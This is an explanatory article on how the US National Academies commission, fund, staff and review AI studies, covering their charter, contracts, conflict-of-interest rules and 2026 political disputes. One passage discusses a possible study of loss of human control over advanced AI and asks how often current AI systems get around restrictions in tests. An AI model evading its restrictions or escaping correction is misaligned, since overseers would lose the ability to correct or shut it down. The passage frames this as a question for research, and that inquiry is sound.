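# How the National Academies Produce AI Studies for the US Government

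## The charter, the law and the units that work on AI

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (NASEM, or the National Academies) are a private, nonprofit institution that writes expert reports for the US government and other sponsors, the bodies that request and pay for studies. The institution includes three honorary academies, which the National Academies' *Purpose* dates as follows: the National Academy of Sciences to 1863, the National Academy of Engineering to 1964 and the National Academy of Medicine to 1970. Membership is an honour conferred by election. The National Research Council, the operating arm overseen by the National Academy of Sciences, produces the studies. About 6,000 experts volunteer for its projects each year, according to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, and they need not belong to any of the three academies.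 The views on AI that headlines attribute to the National Academies therefore usually come from a small group of these volunteers.

Critics say this arrangement is too slow for a technology that changes by the month, and that it is less independent than advertised, whether of sponsors, the members' own interests or politicians. Both complaints depend on the rules, which start with a very short law from the Civil War.

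### The 1863 charter

Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences on March 3, 1863. The charter, lightly reworded in 1998, is now in Title 36 of the U.S. Code, *Patriotic and National Observances, Ceremonies, and Organizations*. A federal charter of this kind creates a corporation, not a government agency.

Under the charter, when the government requests it, the Academy "shall investigate, examine, experiment, and report on any subject of science or art." The Academy may not take compensation for this service, but the government must pay the actual expense from an appropriation for that purpose. The rest of the charter covers the Academy's organisation, property and annual meeting.

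The chapter provides no annual appropriation. The Academy must still answer government requests, so each study needs its own funding. A 1918 executive order on the National Research Council, which later presidents amended, lists the permitted sources: private gifts and bequests, appropriations, grants, contracts and other agreements with agencies. The order also lets an agency skip competitive bidding if it concludes that only the Academy has the expertise, independence and standing the job needs.

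The charter also doesn't give the Academy any power to make an agency follow its advice. An agency can ignore a report on AI that it dislikes. Advice becomes binding only if Congress or an agency writes it into the rules, as happened with a manual on the care of laboratory animals. A lawsuit over that manual led to the law that now governs the committees that study AI for federal agencies.

### Section 15 and the lawsuit behind it

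In 1972 Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act to control the panels that agencies consult. Representative Stephen Horn, who later sponsored an amendment to it, recalled in the Congressional Record's *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* (1997) the worries that the panels seemed disorganised and duplicative and that they often met without the public. The Act covers committees that an agency has "established or utilized." Such a committee must file a charter, announce its meetings, open them to the public, keep detailed minutes and make its documents available for inspection. For 25 years the executive branch assumed that the Act did not apply to the National Academy of Sciences.

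That assumption failed in court. The National Research Council had produced the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* for decades, and federal health regulations required institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health to follow the latest version. In the early 1990s, a committee of 16 began revising it and kept its deliberations closed. Animal-welfare groups sued for access, lost in the trial court, and won on appeal in the D.C. Circuit in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Shalala* (1997).

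The appeals judges accepted that no agency managed the committee. Officials had suggested topics at its first meeting but took no further part, and the Academy's confidentiality rules barred members from discussing the substance with them. The judges still ruled against the Academy because of a 1989 Supreme Court case about the American Bar Association's vetting of judicial nominees. In that case, the Supreme Court had used Academy committees as its model of what Congress meant by "utilized," because Congress had created the Academy to advise the government and public money paid for the advice. The appeals judges criticized the Supreme Court's reading of the legislative history but considered themselves bound by it.

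The ruling alarmed the White House. Its budget director, Franklin Raines, warned that more than 450 Academy panels might fall under the Act, which would almost double the number of committees that agencies had created on their general authority. The Academy objected on grounds of independence, arguing that the Act would bring government officials into the oversight of its committees, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Congress exempts two public bodies from advisory committee act* (1997). It had also told the appeals court that open meetings would inhibit candid exchange among members. According to Horn, even the groups that won the case agreed that the full Act should not apply.

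On November 4, 1997, the Supreme Court declined to hear the Academy's appeal. A House subcommittee held a hearing the next day, and the House passed Horn's bill on November 9. Raines had proposed exempting every outside committee that federal officials do not actually manage or control, but Congress exempted only the committees of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Public Administration, and it attached conditions.

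Those conditions are Section 15, which took effect in December 1997 and now stands as section 1014 of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. The mechanism is indirect. An agency may not use the advice of a committee that the Academy created under an agreement with an agency unless the committee was free of federal management and control, and unless the Academy met these duties:

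- The Academy publishes the names and short biographies of the people it appoints or means to appoint. The public gets a chance to comment beforehand or, where the Academy finds that impracticable, straight afterwards.
- Appointees tell the Academy about any relevant conflicts of interest. The Academy makes its "best efforts" to appoint nobody who has one, unless it judges the conflict unavoidable and promptly discloses it to the public.
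- The Academy makes the same best efforts to balance the membership fairly and to ensure that the final report reflects its own independent judgment.
- The public may attend meetings at which a committee gathers information from outsiders, and may see what those outsiders submit in writing. A committee may deliberate in private, but the Academy then publishes a brief summary with the topics and the names of the members present.
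- The Academy publishes the final report and, after that, the names of the principal outside reviewers who read the draft.

The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act also apply to the rules on meetings and reports. If a study of military AI drew on classified material, for example, the Academy could close the relevant sessions and publish an abridged report. Bruce Alberts, then the Academy's president, promised Congress in a letter that the Academy would not use the exemption for interagency memoranda to close a meeting, but the statute does not include that promise.

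Much of Section 15 leaves the Academy to judge itself. The Academy decides what balance is appropriate and whether a conflict is unavoidable, and "best efforts" is a lenient standard. The penalty for a breach falls on the agency, which loses the right to use the advice. Representative Henry Waxman, a co-sponsor, told the House that agencies bore the burden of ensuring compliance. Section 15 also covers only committees created under an agreement with an agency. If a foundation alone pays for an AI study, the public has to rely on the National Academies' own policies for the same protections.

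An agency's own advisory committee on AI meets the definition in the U.S. Code (2024), which covers groups that agencies set up or use for advice but excludes any committee that the National Academy of Sciences creates. Federal officials take part in the agency's committee, and its members ordinarily have to deliberate in public. With an Academy committee, officials must stay out of the management and the public must stay out of the deliberations. People who want to know how such a committee reached its view of, say, AI and jobs can find out who was in the room and what the agenda was, but not who gave way to whom. Congress accepted this loss of transparency to keep agencies at a distance, and anyone who judges the independence of these reports has to decide whether the tradeoff was justified.

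### Who speaks in each kind of publication

The National Academies publish several kinds of document under the same name, and an agency can use them in very different ways. The National Academies define the main kinds by whose views they present.

A consensus study report presents an appointed committee's agreed view on the questions that its approved statement of task requires it to answer, and typically includes recommendations. After peer review, the report also counts as the position of the National Academies as an institution. The National Academies' review guidelines call for recommendations that name specific actors and stay within those actors' authority or ability.

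Workshop proceedings record what people said at an event. Each opinion or recommendation belongs to the participant who voiced it, and the other participants, the planning committee and the institution do not endorse it. In October 2026, for instance, the agenda for the National Academies' *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* included a discussion of whether it is realistic to expect AI agents to run a power grid autonomously, and the participants' main points were to go into written proceedings. Any view of grid automation in those proceedings will be that of one or more people at a breakout table, not of the National Academies.

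A rapid expert consultation is a short paper by a few named experts on a narrow question. The institution reviews it before release, but the views remain the authors' own, and the authors may not make policy recommendations. In practice, a consultation can still come close to recommending policy. The National Academies promoted one, *Implications of Recent Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), as a source of "policy and research options" and announced it with a statement that society's baseline level of cybersecurity "must rise."

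An agency that wants recommendations endorsed by the National Academies needs a consensus study. The National Academy of Engineering describes four stages. First, staff and board members define the study with the sponsor. Second, the National Academies select and approve a committee. Third, the committee gathers information, deliberates and drafts the report. Fourth, independent experts review the draft.

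### CSTB and the restructuring of 2025

Units within the National Research Council develop the studies and manage them to completion. The unit for computing has long been the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board (CSTB), a standing committee of experts from the field. A separate committee writes the report for each study. The board's members look for emerging issues, start new work and run workshops and public meetings, according to the National Academies' *Computer Science and Telecommunications Board*. One CSTB project is the 2025 consensus study *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, lists it among the institution's main AI reports.

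CSTB sat within the Division on Engineering and Physical Sciences, one of five program divisions. The others covered earth and life studies, health and medicine, behavioral and social sciences and education, and policy and global affairs. In June 2025 the National Academies (2025) announced that most of the work of all five would move into two new centers, the Center for Advancing Science & Technology and the Center for Health, People, & Places, each with six program areas. The Transportation Research Board and the Gulf Research Program would stay largely unchanged. Leaders said they wanted a more nimble organisation and also cited financial sustainability and changing federal budgets. The top leadership changed little. Tina Bahadori, who had run the engineering division, took over the science and technology center (Korsen, 2025, *National Academies Appoint Three Executive Directors for New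 Centers and International Office*).

It is hard to say whether CSTB still exists. Officially it does, since in October 2026 the National Academies still listed it as a standing committee with its work in progress, whereas they listed their old *Health and Medicine Division* as "Recently completed."

The work, however, has moved to a new computing unit in the science and technology center. The National Academies' *Computing Research, Technologies, and Systems Program Area* describes the unit as covering AI, robotics, cybersecurity, quantum information science and human-technology systems. Four of its five listed staff also appear on CSTB's staff list. The project code of the future-of-work study contains CSTB's initials, while that of the 2026 cybersecurity consultation contains the new program area's. In a call for experts with a deadline of January 31, 2026, the National Academies sought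 about 12 volunteers for a "new program committee" in the same area, which resembles a board. They do not appear to have announced who joined it, or that CSTB has closed. Most likely, CSTB survives in name while the program area does its work, and the new committee has replaced the board or soon will.

### AI work in other units

The computing staff have never been the only ones working on AI. The Board on Life Sciences ran *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a consensus study of how AI tools could benefit biology and how people might misuse them. The Board on Human-Systems Integration, which studies how people and machines work together, produced *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The Air Force Studies Board produced *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023), which covers how the service should test systems that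 contain AI.

One of the honorary academies, the National Academy of Medicine, itself issued a code of conduct for AI in health care in May 2025. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* lists the code among its projects, but the code is the academy's own "special publication" and may not have the standing of a consensus study. The National Academies' *Transforming Transportation* (2026) covers AI, digitalisation and automation in transportation.

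Spreading AI work across several units helps sponsors, since a health agency with a question about diagnostic software can go to people who know hospitals. It also means that no single unit is responsible for what the National Academies say about AI as a whole.

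## How an AI study is requested, defined and paid for

An AI study usually starts when a federal agency has a question and money to pay for a study. The National Academies have no standing budget, so staff need a sponsor and can rarely take up an AI problem just because it looks urgent. The sponsor also helps write the question.

### From the first conversation to the start of work

Staff and board members settle a study's questions, duration and cost in their first talks with a sponsor, according to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, a description from about 2016. The questions go into the statement of task, which sets the limits of the final report. Staff later use this statement to work out what expertise the committee needs, so a few words in it can decide whether, for example, any economists take part.

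Under their current principles, the National Academies consider whether a sponsor suits the project and the institution, and they avoid sponsors that people may see as advocates for particular policies. They also want each project to have a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice.

The draft task, work plan and budget then go to the executive committee of the National Research Council's Governing Board. The committee often changes the task during its review, and occasionally turns a study down because the framing is wrong or the subject is outside the institution's purview. Flatly refusing a federal agency would be awkward given the Academy's duty under its charter, so rewording the question is presumably easier.

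Once the executive committee has approved the study and the agency has signed a contract or grant, staff start recruiting members for the study committee. From then on, the sponsor has no control over how the committee works, cannot see the report until peer review is over, and cannot suggest changes. Agency officials may still brief the committee, as other outsiders do.

The sponsor also keeps one formal power, since the National Academies need every sponsor's agreement before they make a substantive change to a project. If a new kind of AI system appears halfway through a study and the committee wants to widen its task to cover it, the agency paying for the study can block the change. The principles don't require this agreement for updates to a draft within the committee's existing task.

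### Contracts without competition

Agencies usually hire the National Academies without competitive bidding, and contract records show two legal grounds for this. The first is a federal purchasing rule that lets an agency go straight to a supplier if no other responsible source can meet its needs. The National Science Foundation (2024) used this ground when it announced a 24-month, fixed-price contract for a study of ethical, safety and security issues in bioeconomy research. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required the study. The second ground is a statute that authorises the agency to skip competition.

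The Army relied on a statute for the contract that later paid for the study of AI and biosecurity. HigherGov's *W911NF23D0002*, a commercial database's record of the contract, lists a May 2023 award with a five-year term and a $30 million ceiling. The contract sets general terms, and the Army places a separate order for each study. The pricing is "cost no fee," so the Army reimburses the Academy's costs and adds no profit. The record lists the award as sole source, but the Pentagon's announcement, which Defense Daily carried, describes an online request for bids that drew one reply.

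Other agencies have similar arrangements. NASA awarded the Academy a sole-source, no-fee contract worth up to about $30.1 million over five years. HigherGov lists a $50 million ceiling for a sole-source contract between the Academy and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

The prices of individual AI studies are harder to find. The Army record doesn't list one for the biosecurity study, but the Army had committed about $6.2 million to all orders under the contract as of April 2025, so it is unlikely to have paid more than that for this one study. The National Science Foundation's *EAGER* record lists a $250,000 grant for a smaller project, a workshop and issue paper on the security of AI systems, running from September 2025 to August 2026. A consensus study should cost considerably more because it involves a committee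 and many more meetings.

### Three routes to an AI report

Congress ordered the future-of-work study in Section 5105 of the 2021 defense act. According to *CIV*, a summary of the section on an online forum, the law required the National Science Foundation to hire the National Academies to study AI's impact on the workforce. Congress was to receive a report with findings and recommendations within two years. The statement of task in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) is more modest and includes the sentence "It will not provide recommendations." The committee was to review current knowledge, "identify key open questions" and describe research opportunities and data needs.

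That sentence removed the part a legislator would probably want most. The committee warned that productivity gains might fall unevenly and might not raise wages broadly, but it could not tell Congress whether to change taxes, training programs or labor law. Neither the task nor the preface explains the omission, so it is unclear whether the National Science Foundation or the National Academies wanted it.

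Congress can be much more specific about what it wants. Section 283 of the same act, which appears in the National Academies' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*, called for a comparison of how China and the United States recruit researchers. It listed eight things the comparison had to cover, including the incentives each Chinese program offers. Even so, if *CIV* describes Section 5105 correctly, a law's explicit request for recommendations can be left out of the study's task.

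The second study began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which in October 2023 directed the Defense Department to commission work on AI and biosecurity. Under the statement of task, which the National Academies publish on the project's page, the committee had to assess "the ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) can increase biosecurity risks." The task also covered how AI could reduce those risks and the use of government biological data to train AI models. Unlike the first study's task, it called for recommendations throughout.

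The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) narrowed its subject to transmissible threats that could cause epidemics or pandemics. That excluded toxins and diseases that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, even though the report's preface recalls the 2001 anthrax attacks as the event that drew attention to biosecurity. The acknowledgments thank the Defense Department for guidance "in forming the scope for the study," so the restriction may well have come from talks with the department.

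President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the National Academies published the report that year anyway. The money came from the Academy itself and from the Army contract, which predated the order. A study with a signed contract can evidently continue after the policy that prompted it is revoked.

In 2024 the Energy Department requested the third study on its own initiative. The subject was foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. According to the National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), three of the department's offices worked with the National Academies on the statement of task. The task was to identify "exemplar use cases," ways to combine the models with traditional methods, ways to check their results, and research areas that deserve investment.

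The task included the trade-offs between investing in foundation models and in other methods, so the committee was free to conclude that the money should go elsewhere. But it included no questions about misuse of the models or their effect on scientists' jobs. The omission of misuse is noticeable because the department oversees nuclear weapons. The report, published in December 2025, is about how the department can develop and use these models for science, and citing it as a general verdict on the technology would overstate its scope.

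### Subjects the National Academies turn away

The National Academies may decline some AI questions before any contract is signed. They say they will not take on work if the evidence base is insufficient, or if the work appears to be advocacy or to have a foregone conclusion. They also say they will avoid projects that would require them to make value judgments.

Read literally, the limits seem to rule out the question of how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, in the sense that they could no longer correct it or shut it down. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate, and expert estimates rest largely on arguments about systems more capable than today's. A committee would also have to make a value judgment early on about how much authority people can hand over before they count as having lost control. A sponsor would be hard to find as well. Foundations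 that pay for work on AI risk often have a public position on how serious it is, and AI companies have a stake in the answer, so the National Academies could reasonably see either as an advocate.

But this literal reading would also rule out a forecast that the National Academies has published. Its future-of-work committee judged that AI was unlikely to outcompete people across nearly all domains in the near future. The same summary reported that experts were divided over the timing of further advances, and the committee had no past cases to count either. If its evidence was good enough for that forecast, "sufficient" can't mean a measured frequency.

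A narrower task would avoid most of the difficulty anyway. The biosecurity study is a useful model, since its task asked how AI could raise the risk and never asked for the odds of an AI-assisted pandemic. The National Academies have since taken on another study in the same area, on how to prepare for and counter new biological threats that people create with AI. A comparable task on control might ask:

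- how often current AI systems get around restrictions in tests
- how well those tests predict behaviour in ordinary use
- which safeguards reduce the problem, and at what cost
- what research would settle the main disagreements among experts

A committee would have evidence to review on these questions, and an agency that buys or tests AI systems could act on the answers. The limits therefore probably exclude the main question but allow most of what a committee could usefully say about it. An official who wants to know whether the danger is nearer 1 percent or 30 percent still won't find out.

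No consensus study appears to have taken up even the narrower version. Kearney's September 2026 summary of the institution's work on AI progress and safety lists projects on research practice, jobs, biotechnology and cybersecurity, but none on loss of control. The summary is a short list of highlights and could have left out a relevant chapter. The principles would not stop an agency from requesting such a study, and the simplest explanation for the gap is that no agency has requested one.

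### Federal money after 2025

Because sponsors bring the questions, which studies get done depends partly on which sponsors can still pay. The National Research Council's spending fell 8 percent, from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025, according to *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026). Spending on its direct work, which includes committee meetings and staff pay, fell 14 percent. Spending that it mostly passes on to others, for example through fellowships, rose 12 percent.

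The council spent less money from two of its main funding agencies than the year before, 27 percent less from the National Science Foundation and 20 percent less from NASA. It spent 10 percent more from a third, the Energy Department, the largest rise from that source since 2016.

The council also lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm* (Mervis, 2025) reports that the council's reorganisation could eliminate up to a fifth of its advisory boards. Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who is co-writing a history of the Academy, told Zhang that the scale of the cancellations was "unprecedented." President Trump and other Republicans then proposed, in 2026, to halt all federal funding for the institution.

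A spokesperson for the National Academies warned against using the 8 percent fall in spending to measure the cancellations. Federal awards often run for several years, so money spent in 2025 may come from an earlier award, and the total doesn't show how many awards agencies terminated or how many new ones they made. The number of lost contracts is better evidence of pressure. The Academy's overall finances were also less dire than the layoffs suggest. It ended 2025 with a surplus of $3.6 million after it cut costs, received more in donations and collected almost four times as much in membership dues.

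For AI, the differences between agencies may matter more than total spending. The National Science Foundation paid for the report on jobs and the workshop on AI security, which both concern effects on the wider public. The Energy Department paid for advice on a technology it wants to use. If the pattern of 2025 continued, the National Academies would probably do more of the kind of work the Energy Department paid for. One year of spending is weak evidence of a trend, for the reasons the spokesperson gave, but the National Academies expect their federal work to follow changing federal priorities, "as it has with every administration."

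### Choosing the question and changing the answer

There is strong evidence that sponsors choose the questions, and the National Academies don't hide this. Some tasks read like an agency's own planning agenda. The task for the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, a study of the computing systems that the National Science Foundation provides to researchers, listed questions under nine headings. One question was how the foundation could ensure that its flagship computing facility "maintains its role," which assumes that it should. The committee's 2026 report urged the foundation to give such systems a higher standing within the agency, which the office that runs them would probably welcome. Framing a question that way could lead to that recommendation even if no one at the foundation influenced the draft.

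People who work for a sponsor or its laboratories can also supply much of the evidence. Of the 18 speakers whom the National Academies thank in the foundation-models report, 12 came from Energy Department laboratories. They know the subject, and the National Academies could hardly leave them out of a report about the department's science, but their institutions stand to gain if the department invests more.

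There is much less evidence that sponsors change the answers. The rules forbid it, and nothing in the published record of the three AI reports shows that a sponsor altered a finding. That record is only mildly reassuring, because drafts and review comments stay confidential even after release, so outsiders cannot compare the final report with earlier versions.

In one famous case, a sponsored report went against the work its sponsors were funding. In 1964 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency, which were paying for research on machine translation, had the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was no immediate prospect of a useful system. US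 government funding for the field then mostly stopped for more than a decade.

ALPAC's unfavorable verdict suggests that agencies don't simply pay for praise of their programs, although an agency that already wanted to cut a program might have welcomed it. The committee judged machine translation mainly by the government's own needs, chiefly for translations from Russian. If it had been given a broader question, it might have reached a more favorable conclusion.

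An institution that depends on federal contracts may also hold back without any official asking it to. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current consensus study, told Zhang that the Academy's leaders had "tried to keep a low profile" to avoid making the Trump administration more hostile. Schekman was describing the leaders' public conduct, not the findings of any report. But the rules that keep sponsors away from a committee's draft would not prevent the same caution from affecting it.

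## Committee selection and conflicts of interest

Sponsors may not change the draft, so a report's conclusions depend mostly on the unpaid volunteers who write it. The rules for choosing these volunteers are much stricter about financial interests than about opinions. An employee of an AI company usually can't join a committee whose advice could affect the company, but someone who campaigns against AI companies usually can. Critics object to that difference, and in 2026 their objection contributed to a threat to cut off the National Academies' federal funding.

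### From nomination to confirmation

Staff look for members partly through public calls for experts, like the one for the new computing program committee, and then draw up a provisional list. A National Academies brochure reprinted by the EPA (2016), the federal environmental regulator, describes the next steps. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves the list, and the names go online for public comment. The National Academies then check the group's expertise and balance and investigate any conflicts of interest. They formally approve the committee only after these checks, and they keep monitoring for new conflicts until the work ends.

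The comment period is the public's only formal chance to influence who serves on a committee. An AI company or a campaign group could object, for example, that a committee has no engineers or too many. The National Academies decide whether to act on such comments.

### Conflict, bias and balance

Each candidate fills in the National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*. Under the version of January 28, 2025, a conflict of interest is a current financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably." Any of these can create one:

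- The candidate, a spouse or partner, or a dependent child owns shares, patents or part of a business. Assets worth less than $15,000 and diversified funds don't count.
- The candidate works for an organisation with money at stake, or gives it paid advice. Even a tiny fee counts.
- The candidate sits on such an organisation's board, represents it or serves as its expert witness, with or without pay.
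- The candidate receives research money from such an organisation, unless it awarded the money on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication.

Most ties that ended within the past five years need only disclosure.

Bias, meaning a strong view or a loyalty to a group, doesn't by itself keep anyone off a committee. The current policy, quoted in a critical letter from Republican leaders of the House Science Committee (2026), accepts members with "strongly held views or biases" but expects them to be "open to new learning." Candidates must list any publications and public statements from the past five years, including social media posts, that take a position on an issue central to the study. They must also list ties to organisations that have taken such a position. The National Academies publish this information when they announce the committee and again in its report.

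Balance applies to the committee as a whole. The policy calls for considering whether the members have "an appropriate range of perspectives," but it does not require equal numbers of sceptics and enthusiasts.

Section 15 allows a person with a financial conflict to serve in rare cases when the conflict is unavoidable, but the Academy must disclose it. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a Washington advocacy group, summarised the test as whether the person's expertise is essential and unavailable elsewhere.

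### Three candidates for a committee on AI regulation

Suppose the National Academies are considering three people for a committee that will recommend how the government should regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI.

If an engineer at one of these companies owned $200,000 of its shares, both the job and the shares would be conflicts, so selling the shares wouldn't be enough. If the engineer also resigned, the old job would no longer be a conflict, but the engineer would have to disclose it for five years.

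In most cases the exception would be hard to justify, because the engineer could brief the committee at an open meeting without joining it. The company could argue that the conflict is unavoidable because only insiders have worked on its newest systems. That argument is stronger for AI than for most subjects, since companies keep much of their AI research private.

A professor who has publicly called for a pause in AI development can serve on a committee, but has to disclose that position because it concerns a central issue. The National Academies should then also appoint members with different views. The professor could even be an unpaid director of a group that campaigns for a pause, if the group has no financial stake in the outcome, but an unpaid director of an AI company would have a conflict.

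A researcher who gets most of their funding from a donor active in AI policy can serve if the donor has no financial stake in AI regulation. If the donor owns a large part of an AI company, the grant is probably a conflict. In either case, under the exception for merit-based grants, a researcher who won the money in open competition, with no restrictions, has no conflict and doesn't have to list the grant among ties to organisations with a public position.

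That exception makes sense for a government science agency that funds thousands of people, but less so for a donor with a political goal, who can pick researchers on merit and still prefer those who already agree. The form ends with a question about anything else that could significantly affect how the public sees the committee's objectivity. A careful researcher would mention the donor there, but this is largely up to them.

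### Industry ties on the computing board

Several members of CSTB, the board that has long overseen most of the institution's AI work, have considerable industry experience. The National Academies list 12 members, including one ex officio. Three work for companies: Ece Kamar at Microsoft, David Luebke at the chipmaker NVIDIA and Kenneth Washington at the medical device maker Medtronic. The chair, Laura Haas, had a long career at IBM, and Nambirajan Seshadri spent 16 years at Broadcom. Most of the others are academics, several of whom have held senior government posts.

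The list has biographies but no conflict disclosures. CSTB doesn't write study reports itself, so it falls under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers oversight boards. Under this policy, a member with a financial conflict stays on the board but may not take part in the related decision. Members must disclose other relevant ties, but only to one another.

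An NVIDIA employee on the board would probably have to recuse themselves if it reviewed a plan to study export limits on AI chips. The National Academies consider such conflicts uncommon because boards give only general direction. But board members also look for new study topics, and an AI company may care as much about which questions a committee studies as about the answers. The public learns less about members' interests at this stage than after a study committee is formed.

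### Earlier evidence of financial ties

Outside groups have also found financial ties among study committee members. Schmidt (2006) reports in *Research Issues* that the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI) spent two and a half years reviewing 21 committees and concluded that one in five members had direct ties to industries with a stake in the outcome. The sample was small, since CSPI put the total number of committees at more than 500. An industry tie is not always a conflict under the rules, and counting ties can't show whether they changed a report.

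A review in the journal *PLOS One* found that six of the 20 members of a National Academies panel on genetically engineered crops had reportable financial conflicts, according to BioEdge's *National Academies respond to conflict of interest claims*. The panel's report disclosed none of them. In 2017 the National Academies agreed to print members' conflicts in their reports, according to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. They also began to review their conflict policy, last updated in 2003 according to The Chronicle of Higher Education.

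A new policy followed in September 2021. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained that it was still too weak because it allowed people with potentially problematic interests and relationships to continue to serve (POGO, 2021).

### Political and legal ties

These critics worried mainly about corporate money. In April 2026 three Republican chairmen on the House Science Committee, led by Brian Babin, complained instead that members of a National Academies committee had links to groups that support lawsuits against oil companies over climate damage. The Academies had appointed the committee in 2024 to update their advice on attribution science, which estimates how much climate change contributed to a particular storm or heat wave. Plaintiffs in these lawsuits can use such estimates in court.

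The chairmen named two members, Joyce Kimutai and Kevin Reed. Kimutai did research for a group whose attribution studies litigants often cite, and took part in a program for judges run by a Columbia University climate law center. Reed had received speaking awards for teaching judges about climate science. The chairmen argued that financial conflicts can disqualify a member, while professional, political and legal ones "cannot" and need only be disclosed. They added that the policy appeared "to have been relaxed on January 30, 2025."

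Their main point is largely correct, as the example of the invented professor shows, but they overstated it for legal ties. A current expert witness for an organisation with money at stake has a conflict of interest even if unpaid, so someone testifying for a city in a climate lawsuit could well be ineligible. Teaching judges is a much weaker tie.

The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group with very different politics, made a similar complaint in *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*. It objected to a committee on the use of monkeys and other primates in research, where ten of the 13 members had used animals in their own work. The group thought that a livelihood built on animal research should matter as much as a tie to a company. Similarly, a committee of AI professors might recommend more money for AI research, which would benefit their whole field, and merit-based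 grants would not count as a conflict for any of them.

The claim that the National Academies relaxed the policy in January 2025 has less support. The chairmen named no provision that had changed, and they asked how the new version differed from the last. But the National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) was broader than the current form, which bars people only for financial conflicts. The 2003 policy defined a conflict as a financial or other interest that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. It also treated some biases, such as total commitment to one position, as serious enough to exclude a person.

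The grounds for excluding someone from a committee have narrowed since 2003, but this may have happened in 2021 rather than 2025. The public can now also see members' relevant statements, in addition to their conflicts of interest.

The National Academies may have made the 2025 revision to remove language that could cost them federal money, rather than to address conflicts of interest. They revised the policy for oversight boards on the same day, just after President Trump issued orders against diversity programs. That policy gives age, employment sector and location as examples of the backgrounds to consider, but not race or sex.

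The National Academies have not publicly answered the criticism in any detail. They told the House committee that some of the information it wanted about the attribution committee was confidential, and they did not respond to Zhang's questions for *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (2026). In July the House Republicans wrote again and expressed interest in legislation covering the National Academies "as a whole," which could also change the rules for AI committees.

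One case suggests that committee members can lose their seats over non-financial ties. In January 2025 the National Academies removed a panel member who led work on climate litigation at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, on the same day that an oil industry blog criticised the scientist for saying that attribution science has a role in lawsuits. Another member resigned, fearing that conservative groups and the Trump administration would target the panel. Without knowing the National Academies' reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the removal was an ordinary decision about balance or a response to pressure. An AI researcher with a public position on regulation would have reason to worry about being removed in the same way.

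### The judges' manual

A second climate dispute did more damage. It concerned the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for federal judges that the National Academies produce with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education arm of the courts. The fourth edition, published in December 2025, included a new chapter on climate science by Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University. Twenty-seven state attorneys general demanded the chapter's withdrawal on January 29, 2026, according to Wentz and Horton's own account, *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"* (2026). The judicial center soon took the chapter offline. Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to do the same.

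In May, 11 Republican lawmakers asked the White House to investigate whether the National Academies should lose all federal funding. They argued that the chapter's reviewers did not include scientists with differing views on climate, and that its authors and funders had conflicts of interest. *Republican Lawmakers Suggest Cutting Off Funding for National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reported that when a former White House chief of staff called for ending the institution's contracts, budget director Russ Vought replied "On it." On July 19, three days after the attribution report came out, President Trump ordered officials to consider suspension or debarment, a formal ban on federal contracts or grants. In *Trump threatens National Academies over climate work* (Clark, 2026), a spokesperson said the institution remained committed to "independent, objective scientific advice."

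The chapter was not a consensus study. The National Academies' *Science for Judges* classifies the manual as "Other" and describes it as a collection of individually authored chapters. A committee chose the topics and authors, approved the chapters and sent the manual for outside review, but it did not have to agree on findings of its own. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how consensus studies work.

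The committee's role still makes the National Academies responsible for the choice of authors. The House Republicans alleged that Michael Burger, who directs the Columbia center and works with a law firm suing oil companies, had contributed substantially to the chapter without credit. If that is true, readers needed to know about his role and weren't told. Wentz and Horton defended the chapter in a statement in Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* (2026), saying that outside scientists and judges had reviewed it and that it met the same standards as every other chapter. The manual's new edition also has guidance on AI, which any fault in the general process could affect too.

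On August 7, after McNutt had left the presidency, the Academy took the chapter down. The National Academies' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review of how the institution had produced the chapter and stressed that the validity of climate science was not in question. Taking the chapter down is hard to reconcile with the National Academies' promise not to remove past reports that have passed peer review, though that promise arguably doesn't cover a multi-author manual.

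*National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that the review should finish by the fall. The National Academy of Sciences did not announce that the review had begun until October 15, on its page *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual*. It does not appear to have published any results by early December.

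### What debarment would mean for AI studies

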